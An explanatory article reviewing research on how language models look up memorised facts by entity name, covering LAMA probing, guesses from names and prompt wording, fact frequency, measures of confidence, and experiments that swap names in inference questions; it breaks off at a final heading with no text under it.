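# How language models look up memorised facts by entity name, and the confident errors that result

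## What it means for a language model to store and look up a fact

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. In the process it also learns facts about the world, so it can answer many factual questions without consulting a document. Some of its wrong answers follow a recognisable pattern. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago", where Obama made his early career, instead of Honolulu, where he was born. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example only to illustrate a type of error, since its own data cover parents, spouses and dates of birth. Chicago is hardly a random choice, though. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) had already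 used almost the same sentence, with Chicago as the place that appears most often beside Obama's name in the training text.

One explanation is that training stores facts in the model under the names of the people, places and things they concern, and a name in a question retrieves the facts stored under it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) describe names as "indices" to memory. They found that swapping in names with no bearing on the inference changed models' answers to inference questions. A lookup of this kind could fail as the Chicago answer does, by finding the right entity but retrieving the wrong fact about it.

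A model can guess from general patterns without storing anything about the person. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored that fact about Lindgren, or it may have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Elazar and colleagues distinguish several shortcuts. A model might repeat the answer from a sentence it memorised, give whatever most often follows "was born in" regardless of the person, or give whatever most often appears with the person regardless of the question. The last shortcut blurs the line between lookup and guessing, because the model uses the name as a key but retrieves associated words rather than a fact.

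The model may also reason from the prompt, but only where the prompt supplies relevant information. Suppose the prompt states that George Bush resided in Texas and asks whether it follows that he is a politician from Texas. It does not follow, and a model that reasoned only from the prompt would answer no, whatever its training text contained about Bush. Elazar and colleagues expect a model to use different strategies for different inputs, so evidence for one strategy on one set of questions does not rule out the others.

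### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The two models that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An unusual name is split into several tokens, so the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". For any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. The program then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). It appends that token and repeats the calculation. The model computes the probability of "Honolulu" in the same way as that of "the", and nothing in the procedure marks a prediction as a statement of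 fact.

The model's weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same from one question to the next. The model's parametric memory is the information it retains in its weights from training, as opposed to the text in the prompt.

Most current language models share a design, the transformer, in which each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts out as a fixed entry for the token. A stack of layers then adds to it, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used and 28 in the other model, GPT-J. Leaving out some details, they write the step at layer $\ell$ for position $i$ as

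$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x$ is the vector, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer adds. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An attention head copies information only from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP layer transforms one position at a time, and many researchers think these layers hold much of the stored knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

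*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which a model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball". An attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers there combine the two names and add what the model has stored about him, and another attention head carries the result to the end of the sentence. Because information moves only forwards through the text, the last token of a name is the first position where the whole name is available.

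### Facts, names and two kinds of memory

In most experiments on factual memory, researchers break a fact into a subject (the thing asked about), a relation (what the question asks about it) and an attribute (the answer). In "Paris is the capital of France", the subject is "Paris", the relation is "is the capital of" and the attribute is "France". Because the same fact can be worded in many ways, researchers write a set of templates for each relation, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y", and can replace X with any subject.

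The subject is an entity, meaning a particular named person, place, organisation, work or thing. The model receives a surface form, which is one way of writing that name. "Barack Obama", "President Obama" and the misspelt "Barak Obama" are three different strings of tokens for one man. One string can also refer to several entities. Cheang and colleagues left questions about record labels out of their data because many songs share a title, so the title alone does not identify the song. A lookup by name therefore requires mapping the string to the entity and mapping the entity to the attribute that the relation specifies.

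Memorising a fact differs from memorising a passage. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) call memorisation verbatim when a model reproduces a run of training tokens exactly. They test for it by giving the model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it generates the rest. They call memorisation factual when the model retains the content but can express it in different words, and they test for it by asking about something the model saw only inside a document. The two overlap. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, points out that a model that has memorised a sentence stating a fact has also memorised the fact, though in a low-level form. That memory may be of little use when a question is worded differently from the original sentence, and Elazar and colleagues expect a model that relies on it to fail on a paraphrase.

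To see how the two kinds of memory develop, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about invented events, which no model could have seen before. They then trained open models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. Varied documents taught the facts better than structured lists did, although the lists state each fact most directly. When the invented share rose to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorise the passages without ever generalising from them. The researchers acknowledge that some results suggest the models picked up the general character of the invented texts more than the individual facts.

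*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) makes a related distinction between learning facts and learning which words appear together. It reports that models are biased towards learning the word statistics, and that the two kinds of learning are stored in different layers. Resetting the upper layers after training on narrative text removed some of the word statistics and improved the learning of facts. The experiments added new facts to models that had already finished their main training, so they do not show whether the same division arises in a model trained from scratch.

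### Changing the question and changing the model

Evidence about factual memory comes from behavioural tests and causal interventions. In a behavioural test, researchers change the question and compare the model's answers. This requires no access to the weights, so it works on commercial models as well as open ones. Changing only the name in a question can show that the answer depends on the name, but not how the model gets from the name to the answer.

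A model can answer a query correctly without recalling a memorised fact. Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 queries that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of the answers likely relied on shortcuts. They also judged that 365 of the queries concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised, based on how few people read the relevant Wikipedia pages.

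A model can have a fact stored and still answer a question about it wrongly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked a model each question six times and kept the questions that it answered correctly every time. Under a different prompt, the same models got between about 4% and 14% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses and also contained fewer worked examples. Researchers therefore distinguish encoding, which is having a fact in the weights, from recall, which is producing it when asked.

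A causal intervention changes a model's internal computation while it runs. Geva and colleagues block the final position from receiving anything from the tokens of the subject's name, over a few layers at a time, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. A steep fall shows that information the answer depends on travels directly from the name to the final position at those layers. It does not show what that information is or where the model stores it. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is used to look for the location. The experimenter garbles the name, then restores internal vectors one place at a time to find which ones bring the answer back.

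Flaws in the questions used for an intervention also affect its results. Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers, drawn by the same procedure that produced the 1,209 queries, so their average may mix real recall with shortcuts that happened to give the right answer. When Saynova and colleagues traced exact recall, shortcuts and guesses separately, the patterns differed. Intervention results can also be circular. Cheang and colleagues sorted wrong answers by how strongly blocking the subject's tokens disturbed the model's output, which guarantees that blocking will look important in one of the resulting groups. They acknowledge this and add a check that does not depend on the sorting, in which they corrupt the vectors at the name and at the final position. Because all such work requires access to the model's internals, outside researchers do it on open models, often fairly small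 ones.

The evidence is most persuasive when the two methods are combined. Simhi and colleagues first used repeated questions to separate facts a model could produce from facts it could not. They then tested this division by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering adds no outside information, so it should help only where the model already stores the fact. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts the model could produce, and 5% to 7% of errors on facts it had never produced. That gap supports the division between the groups, but it is much weaker evidence about any single fact, since steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected.

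The most direct experiment would be to change the training text, for instance so that a different city appears most often with Obama's name, and then train the model again. Elazar and colleagues consider this highly impractical for large models. They instead estimate the effect from existing data and adjust statistically for other influences, because a correlation alone between word counts and answers would not show that the counts cause the answers. The accuracy of their estimate depends on their assumptions about which factors influence which others.

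### Three meanings of "confident"

A confident error can mean a wrong answer that the model assigns a high probability, repeats when asked again, or states without any sign of doubt.

Token probability comes straight from the model's output. An answer usually spans several tokens, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, combine their probabilities by taking the geometric mean, which avoids penalising long answers. The result depends heavily on the surrounding text, so a token probability means little unless the prompt is also known. Across five open models and four sets of questions, they scored identical answers in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer along with a statement of confidence. By the first figure the models mostly look underconfident relative to their accuracy,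 and by the second they look overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set.

When a commercial service hides the probabilities, experimenters can measure agreement across samples instead. They ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers conflict. One advantage is that two spellings of the same answer count as one, provided the answers are compared by meaning. Saynova and colleagues use a stricter version that requires an answer to rank among the model's top three predictions under at least five paraphrases of the question. An answer can stay the same when the question is repeated but change when it is reworded, as in the polar bear example. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes in its review of these measures that a model can also repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact.

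Readers see how assertively a model words its answer. "Obama was born in Chicago" is more assertive than "I think it may have been Chicago". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a second language model to score the assertiveness of such phrasing from 0 to 1. For short answers, the scores have a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. A model can also state its confidence as a number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether this number simply reports the token probabilities or reflects a fuller assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

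An unhedged claim from a language model is weak evidence that the model would give the same answer again. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how decisively a model phrases a claim with how often its resampled answers conflict. It reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that the two match perfectly and 0.5 means that they are unrelated.

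Token probability, agreement across samples and stated confidence can also all fail to flag the same error, because a wrong association may be as strong as a right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports wrong answers with high probability and little variation in meaning across samples, from models that could produce the correct answer. Cheang and colleagues measured how well token probability separates correct answers from errors that depend strongly on the subject, such as one linking Obama to Chicago. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, token probability scored 0.49 in Llama-3 and 0.46 in Mistral. Agreement across five samples scored about 0.62 in both. They did not test stated confidence.

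## Do probing tests measure stored facts or guesses?

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, short for Language Model Analysis, one of the earliest tests of factual knowledge in language models. It uses sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", where the right answer is "Florence". Under the paper's definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing word. But a model could also guess "Florence", because Dante sounds Italian and Florence is a common answer to questions about Italian birthplaces.

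### The LAMA probe

Most LAMA items come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation and left the attribute blank. They used only single-token answers and had every model rank the same list of about 21,000 candidates. The main score is the percentage of items on which the right word ranks first, averaged over relations.

The best model in Petroni and colleagues' comparison was BERT-large, with 340 million parameters. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting how a text continues. BERT-large scored 32.3% on the Wikidata items. A conventional program that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%, when given the Wikipedia sentences that state the tested facts and generous help in matching names to entities. BERT-large was given no such sentences, so its similar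 score looked like evidence that the facts were in its weights.

Petroni and colleagues also argued that the scores were a lower bound on the facts a model had stored, because a different template might bring out a fact that the first one missed. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched automatically for better templates and raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%, which they presented as a tighter lower bound.

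The lower-bound argument only works if correct answers come from stored facts, and some of the original results gave reason to doubt that they do. Always giving the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject, would score 22.0% on the Wikidata items, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. BERT-large was also more accurate when the attribute appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did, as one would expect from a model that tends to give common answers. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned which subjects and attributes appear together without understanding the sentences that connect them.

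### Guesses from the form of a name

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) compare BERT to a person taking a quiz about actors' native languages. The person correctly answers French for Jean Marais, but answers Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, gave the same two answers. It also answered Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

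To measure how much such guesses contribute, Poerner and colleagues deleted LAMA items in which the subject's name hints at the answer. They first removed every item whose answer appears inside the name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all items and 81% of those about manufacturers. For items about people, they asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", once for each part of the person's name. If the correct answer to the original item was among BERT's top three completions for either part, they deleted the item. This second filter removed 58% of the items about native languages and 56% of those about nationality.

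| Model | All items | Answer not in the name | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| BERT-base with entity vectors in place of names | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The last row of the table is a useful control. For this version, Poerner and colleagues replaced the tokens of the name with a single vector for the entity, computed from Wikipedia, so BERT could not see how the name was spelled. This version's score hardly changed when they removed the items with helpful names. If those items were just about easier facts, its score should have fallen too.

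However, the fall in BERT's score doesn't measure how often it guessed, because the filters remove any item whose name offers a clue, whether or not the model used it. BERT may well have learned that Jean Marais spoke French. BERT-base also kept more than two thirds of its original score, and BERT-large kept three quarters. The form of the name therefore explains part of the result on LAMA, but most of it remains unexplained.

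### Guesses from the wording of the prompt

The template can suggest an answer even without a name. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 Wikidata relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation appearing equally often. The five most common answers to a relation cover an average of 48% of its items in LAMA but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large still gave its five most common predictions for 52% of the WIKI-UNI items, compared with 58% of the LAMA items, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

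Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well as the answer, leaving sentences like "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of predictions correlated above 0.6 with the one BERT-large produced with the subjects included. They call the process "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the likely answers and the subject moderately influences which one is chosen.

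These correlations compare overall distributions, so they do not show which individual answers were guesses. BERT-large's accuracy on WIKI-UNI also suggests that its answers depend considerably on the subject. The most common answer to a relation covers only 1.7% of its WIKI-UNI items on average, so a model that ignored the subject could not have scored much above that. BERT-large scored 16.5%, and it must have gained the difference by using the subject, either to recall facts or to guess from the form of the name. Some of the drop in accuracy from LAMA to WIKI-UNI may also have nothing to do with guessing, since giving rare answers the same weight as common ones probably makes the facts more obscure.

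The results are more damaging to the search for better templates. Cao and colleagues found that a template scored higher when the model's predictions from it, with the subject hidden, were distributed more like the correct answers in LAMA. For the question of where someone worked, the hand-written template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%. A template from Jiang and colleagues, "x was born in y", scored 40.3% on the same question, even though it is about birthplace. Higher accuracy of this kind cannot be a tighter lower bound on the facts about workplaces that the model has stored.

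Other researchers changed the sentence around the blank. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) negated LAMA's templates and, in another version, put a wrong word and a question mark, such as "Talk?", before the statement. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this literature, reports that BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when experimenters added negations or irrelevant statements. These failures show that nearby words can override or distort an answer, but the fact may still be stored in the weights. Elazar and colleagues also cite a hypothesis by Dufter and colleagues (2021) that BERT could answer without any stored facts by narrowing the vocabulary to words of the right type, such as cities, and choosing the one most similar to the subject.

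### Separating recall from shortcuts

Based on these objections, Saynova and colleagues developed a procedure for sorting a model's predictions into four types: exact recall of a fact, heuristics (a stable answer based on a cue in the name or template), guesswork (an answer of the right type that changes when the question is reworded) and ordinary text continuation, where the predicted word does not state a fact.

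For exact recall, they required a prediction to be correct, stable across paraphrases and free of any cue that their filters could detect. The subject also had to be fairly well known, with a score above 1,000 based on Wikipedia page views. The filters check whether the answer appears in the subject's name, whether the model associates the name with the predicted place, and whether the model makes the same prediction when "He", "She" or "It" replaces the subject. For heuristics, they used a name generator to invent people, towns, companies and bands, and checked that none of the names appeared in Wikidata, so that the model could not have memorised facts about them. GPT-2 XL still gave Japan as the country of citizenship of the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi, which fits the name, and Canada for Balo Windhair, which fits the prompt template.

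Earlier studies had treated 1,209 GPT-2 XL answers as factual recall. The filters flagged 335 of these for a cue in the prompt alone, 155 for a cue in the person's name alone, and 20 for both. After Saynova and colleagues also set aside the obscure subjects, about 478 answers (40%) remained that may be exact recall. Some of those could still be guesses, because the original data have only one wording per fact and so can't be used to check whether the model's answer stays the same when the wording changes.

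They then blocked the final position in GPT-2 XL from receiving information from the subject's tokens. The probability of the prediction fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text, but barely fell for heuristics. Causal tracing showed a clear peak only for exact recall, at the last token of the subject in the model's middle MLP layers. Yet when they mixed the three kinds of factual prediction in roughly equal parts, the average showed the same peak. An average over correct answers can therefore suggest a mechanism that operated in only about a third of them.

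Some of the internal differences may reflect how familiar the name is rather than how the model reached its answer, because the exact-recall examples all concern well-known subjects and the heuristics examples all concern invented ones. A fairer comparison would include well-known people for whom the model demonstrably relies on a cue.

The filters also miss some guesses, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-2 XL made 1,771 stable predictions about invented subjects for which no filter found a cue. For example, it linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, possibly because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. No filter checks whether part of an unfamiliar name matches a famous one. A correct answer that passes every filter is therefore a good candidate for recall, but it could still be a guess.

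### One correct answer and three ways to reach it

LAMA contains the item "Adolphe Adam died in ___". Adam, a French composer, died in Paris, and BERT-large ranked Paris first, well ahead of London. BERT-large could have learned where Adam died, but it could also have inferred from his name that he was French and chosen the French capital, or favoured Paris after the words "died in".

Two changes to the sentence, both based on the controls that Saynova and colleagues used, would help distinguish these explanations. One replaces the name with a pronoun, and the other uses an invented French name, which keeps the name cue and the wording but removes anything the model could have learned about Adam. The table shows the answers to expect if each explanation applied alone.

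| Sentence | Recall | Name cue | Prompt cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolphe Adam died in ___ | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| He died in ___ | No preference for Paris | No preference for Paris | Paris |
| (Invented French name) died in ___ | No preference for Paris | Paris | Paris |

The invented name is the more informative of the two changes, because it also detects a model that needs both cues together. If Paris is no longer the top answer with the invented name, something specific to Adolphe Adam must have produced the original answer. A single invented name is not enough, though. GPT-2 XL associated the invented Adolphe Trudeau with Quebec, and Saynova and colleagues suggest that a stronger association may have overridden the question. Testing several invented names would show whether a result depends on an association that one of them happens to have.

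If the model answers Paris for the invented names too, the cues are enough to produce the answer, but the model may still remember where Adam died. A better test would then use people whose cues point to the wrong answer, as Daniel Ceccaldi's name does for his native language. Even if the result clearly favours recall, the model may have learned only that Adam's name often appears near the word "Paris", rather than that he died there. Questions about Adam that have a different city as the answer can help to distinguish these two possibilities.

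### Evidence from how often facts appear

A guess based on a French-sounding name should work as well for an obscure person as for a famous one, whereas a model that learns facts about individuals from text should do better on people the text mentions often. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* with PopQA, about 14,000 questions that cover 16 relations and ask about subjects of widely varying popularity. They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models.

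Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for the smallest version of GPT-Neo. One exception was questions about a subject's country, which the models answered well regardless of popularity. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in the names. Questions about directors and authors were harder, and the larger models' accuracy on them depended heavily on popularity. Comparing accuracy with popularity can therefore help show which kinds of question a model can guess.

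Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in the training text itself that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

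How often the subject or the answer appeared on its own predicted accuracy much less well than how often they appeared together. Among questions where the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither individual count was related to accuracy. Popularity may therefore predict accuracy in PopQA mainly because popular subjects appear more often alongside their attributes.

The correlation might exist because questions about rare facts are harder for some other reason. Kandpal and colleagues found that people did best on the questions with the fewest documents, but those people had the relevant text in front of them, so their results are weak evidence of how hard the questions are to answer from memory. Kandpal and colleagues got better evidence by retraining a model with 4.8 billion parameters, a kind of experiment that Elazar and colleagues had thought impractical. They chose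 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many such documents and changed little on those that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall.

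These results are strong evidence that models answer many questions from memory, but they do not show how a model finds the right memory. The count of documents that mention both Dante and Florence is the same whether the question names Dante and asks for the city or names Florence and asks for the poet, so it cannot show that the model looks up the fact by the subject's name. Accuracy would also rise with repetition if a model memorised whole sentences, or learned only that the two names tend to appear together. To test whether models look up facts by name, an experimenter has to keep the entity the same and change how its name is written, as the RedirectQA dataset does.

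These studies also led to pessimistic forecasts about rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, GPT-3 scored 19% and a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo scored 16%. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion ($10^{18}$) parameters to match people on rare facts. Both groups took low scores to mean that the models had not learned the facts. But *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models often have rare facts encoded but fail to recall them.

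### How researchers measure factual knowledge now

Fill-in-the-blank items suit BERT, which sees the words on both sides of the gap, better than they suit models that only predict what comes next. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) warns that these items can underestimate what next-word models recall, and describes a shift towards ordinary questions like those in PopQA. It adds that a dataset containing only questions cannot be used to check reliably whether an answer stays the same when the writing style changes.

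Calderon and colleagues address several of the older problems in WikiProfile, a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact they ask ten questions instead of one. An automated pipeline selects facts whose answers should be hard to guess from the preceding text, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They collect eight responses to each question, which a second language model marks. With $c_q$ correct and $i_q$ incorrect responses to question $q$, the grade for the question is

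$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

They count a fact as encoded if the model's grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the answer. They count it as known only if the grade is above 0.5 on all four further questions. Two of these ask for the attribute and two ask for the subject, each in a different wording. This is much stricter than LAMA, which counted a fact as known after one correct completion. However, the pipeline and the marking both rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also one of the 13 models tested. A model's judgment that an answer is hard to guess is also weaker evidence than a control with invented names.

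Other current tests use multiple-choice questions, where a model can score by luck and may favour particular answer letters. *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, measures this bias as the percentage of answers that would have to change for the model's letters to match the distribution in the answer key. For Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model not yet trained to follow instructions, the figure was 38.3 points without worked examples in the prompt and 11.2 with them. *CARTE* also offers "I don't know" as an option, but most of the competitive models rarely choose it, so their scores still include guesses.

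## Experiments that swap the names in an inference question

Counting documents can show that a model learned a fact from text, but not that it finds the fact by name. To look for signs of lookup by name, McKenna and colleagues asked models whether one sentence follows from another, then replaced the names in both sentences. The correct answers do not depend on the names, so a model that used only the sentences in the prompt would give the same answers as before.

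### The inference task and the check on memory

In an inference question, the model should accept a premise as true and decide whether it entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube". Owning does not entail buying, because a company can also own something it built itself.

Most of the experiments use a dataset called Levy/Holt. Each of its sentences has a single predicate, such as "bought" or "owns", and the premise and hypothesis contain the same two entities. The inference from "bought" to "owns" is valid whoever the buyer is, so answering correctly requires knowing what the predicates mean but nothing about the entities. McKenna and colleagues used only the questions in which entailment runs in one direction, because these are harder than recognising paraphrases. This subset has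 1,784 test questions, half of which are true entailments.

The researchers tested LLaMA-65B from Meta, GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and PaLM-540B from Google. GPT-3.5 had received further training to follow instructions, while the other two had only learned to predict text. Each prompt joined the two sentences, as in "If Google bought YouTube, then Google owns YouTube", and offered "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as answers. The researchers counted the last two as "no entailment". They put four worked examples before each question because without them the models performed poorly, with LLaMA and PaLM close to chance.

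The researchers checked whether a model had a hypothesis in memory by showing it the hypothesis alone and asking whether it was true, false or unknown. They treated the hypothesis as attested if the model answered "true". They use the term "attestation bias" for a model's tendency to judge that an attested hypothesis follows from the premise, whatever the premise is.

This check measures which statements the model labels true, and these may differ from the statements in its training text. A model might label a statement true because it sounds plausible, just as BERT could predict that someone with a French name spoke French. Attestation bias may therefore include some preference for plausible conclusions as well as memorised ones.

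### Conclusions that do not follow from the premise

In the first experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the predicate of each premise with a random one and left the names and the hypothesis unchanged. For example, they replaced the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with one stating that he resided in Texas, and kept the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The new premise almost never entails the hypothesis, so a model should nearly always answer "no entailment".

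GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed 41.3% of the attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Since LLaMA and PaLM had no training in following instructions, the bias must already arise when a model learns to predict text. McKenna and colleagues warn that a model using a company's rulebook to answer questions could affirm rules it had read elsewhere.

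Some of these affirmations were correct. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand and found that 9.6% were true entailments by accident and another 3.8% were undecidable. If these cases were spread evenly, they would raise both of GPT-3.5's percentages and could not explain the gap. But they may not be, because a very general hypothesis, such as "ephedrine is used in medicine", is more likely to be attested and more likely to follow from a random premise.

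We can roughly check how much this matters from the published figures. GPT-3.5 affirmed about 74% of the original questions, including 77.6% of those with attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the rest, so it must have treated about three quarters of the hypotheses as attested. Even if every accidental entailment had an attested hypothesis and GPT-3.5 affirmed it, these would account for only 13 of its 41 affirmations per 100 attested hypotheses. The undecidable cases could account for another 5. That leaves 23, which is still more than the 19 for unattested hypotheses, though the gap is much smaller.

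McKenna and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to treat the statements as hypothetical and ignore whether they were true. The two rates fell only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, so the model's answers still depended on attestation almost as much as before.

Attested and unattested hypotheses are different sentences, so the attested ones may have other features that make a model more likely to answer "yes", such as more common predicates. To show that memory is responsible, an experimenter has to make the same inference question unfamiliar. McKenna and colleagues did this by changing the names.

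### Replacing the names

The experiments replaced the names with type labels, rare names or frequent names, using the same new name in the premise and the hypothesis. For example, the original question might be whether "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice". With type labels, India becomes "location X" and rice becomes "food Y". With rare names, the premise becomes "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies", and with frequent names it becomes "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith".

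The researchers drew the rare names from the least common 5% of entities in a large collection of news, and the frequent names from the most common 5%. They replaced each name with one for the same type of entity, because some predicates change their meaning with the type. For instance, running a company is different from running software. Matching the types should keep the correct answer the same.

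In the table, recall means the percentage of true entailments that the model labels "entail", not the retrieval of facts from memory. Precision is the percentage of the model's "entail" answers that are correct. The last two columns can be calculated from these figures because the data contains equal numbers of true entailments and non-entailments.

| Model | Names | Recall | Precision | "Entail" answers per 100 true entailments | Accuracy |
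|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Original | 68.4 | 67.0 | 102 | 67% |
| LLaMA-65B | Type labels | 66.9 | 69.0 | 97 | 68% |
| LLaMA-65B | Rare | 63.8 | 64.0 | 100 | 64% |
| LLaMA-65B | Frequent | 53.7 | 67.2 | 80 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 92.3 | 62.4 | 148 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | Type labels | 75.7 | 65.1 | 116 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rare | 66.5 | 65.5 | 102 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Frequent | 55.3 | 68.8 | 80 | 65% |
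| PaLM-540B | Original | 76.2 | 72.8 | 105 | 74% |
| PaLM-540B | Type labels | 50.8 | 79.8 | 64 | 69% |
| PaLM-540B | Rare | 58.7 | 69.5 | 84 | 66% |
| PaLM-540B | Frequent | 52.4 | 70.8 | 74 | 65% |

Recall fell in every condition and for every model. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models had used the original names as "indices" to memories of the statements, and that the new names did not lead to those memories. They also found lower recall with frequent names than with rare ones, and take this to mean that the more a model has read about an entity, the worse it is at drawing new inferences about it.

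### Less willing to affirm, or less able to infer?

Precision hardly changed or even rose as recall fell, so the fall in recall need not mean that the models reasoned worse. The pattern is clearest in GPT-3.5. With the original names, for every 100 true entailments and 100 non-entailments, it answered "entail" for about 92 of the entailments and 56 of the non-entailments, or 148 in all. With frequent names, it did so for 55 of the entailments and 25 of the non-entailments, or 80 in all. It answered "entail" far less often, whether or not that was correct, and its accuracy fell by only about three points.

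This is still consistent with attestation bias. GPT-3.5's judgment of whether a hypothesis was true matched the correct answer to the inference question on only 947 of the 1,784 questions, or 53%. Relying on such memories therefore adds nearly as many wrong affirmations as right ones. If new names prevent the model from using them, it should affirm less often without becoming much less accurate, as GPT-3.5 did. PaLM's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 74% to 65% with frequent names.

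The models also became somewhat worse at telling true entailments from false ones, by a measure that does not depend on how readily they say "entail". McKenna and colleagues used a separate set of 630 development questions and scored how well the models' probabilities separated the two, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With frequent names, the score fell from 49.2 to 34.2 for GPT-3.5, from 60.9 to 35.3 for PaLM, and only from 30.0 to 26.3 for LLaMA. The researchers chose the best prompt template separately for each condition, so a badly suited template is unlikely to explain the drop.

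The loss of memorised facts probably does not explain all of this decline, because attestation predicted the correct answer so poorly. Strange combinations of names may also make a sentence harder for a model to process. The recall figures alone are therefore good evidence that names affect how often a model affirms an inference, but they overstate how much the swaps reduced its ability to infer.

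### Are the names really indices?

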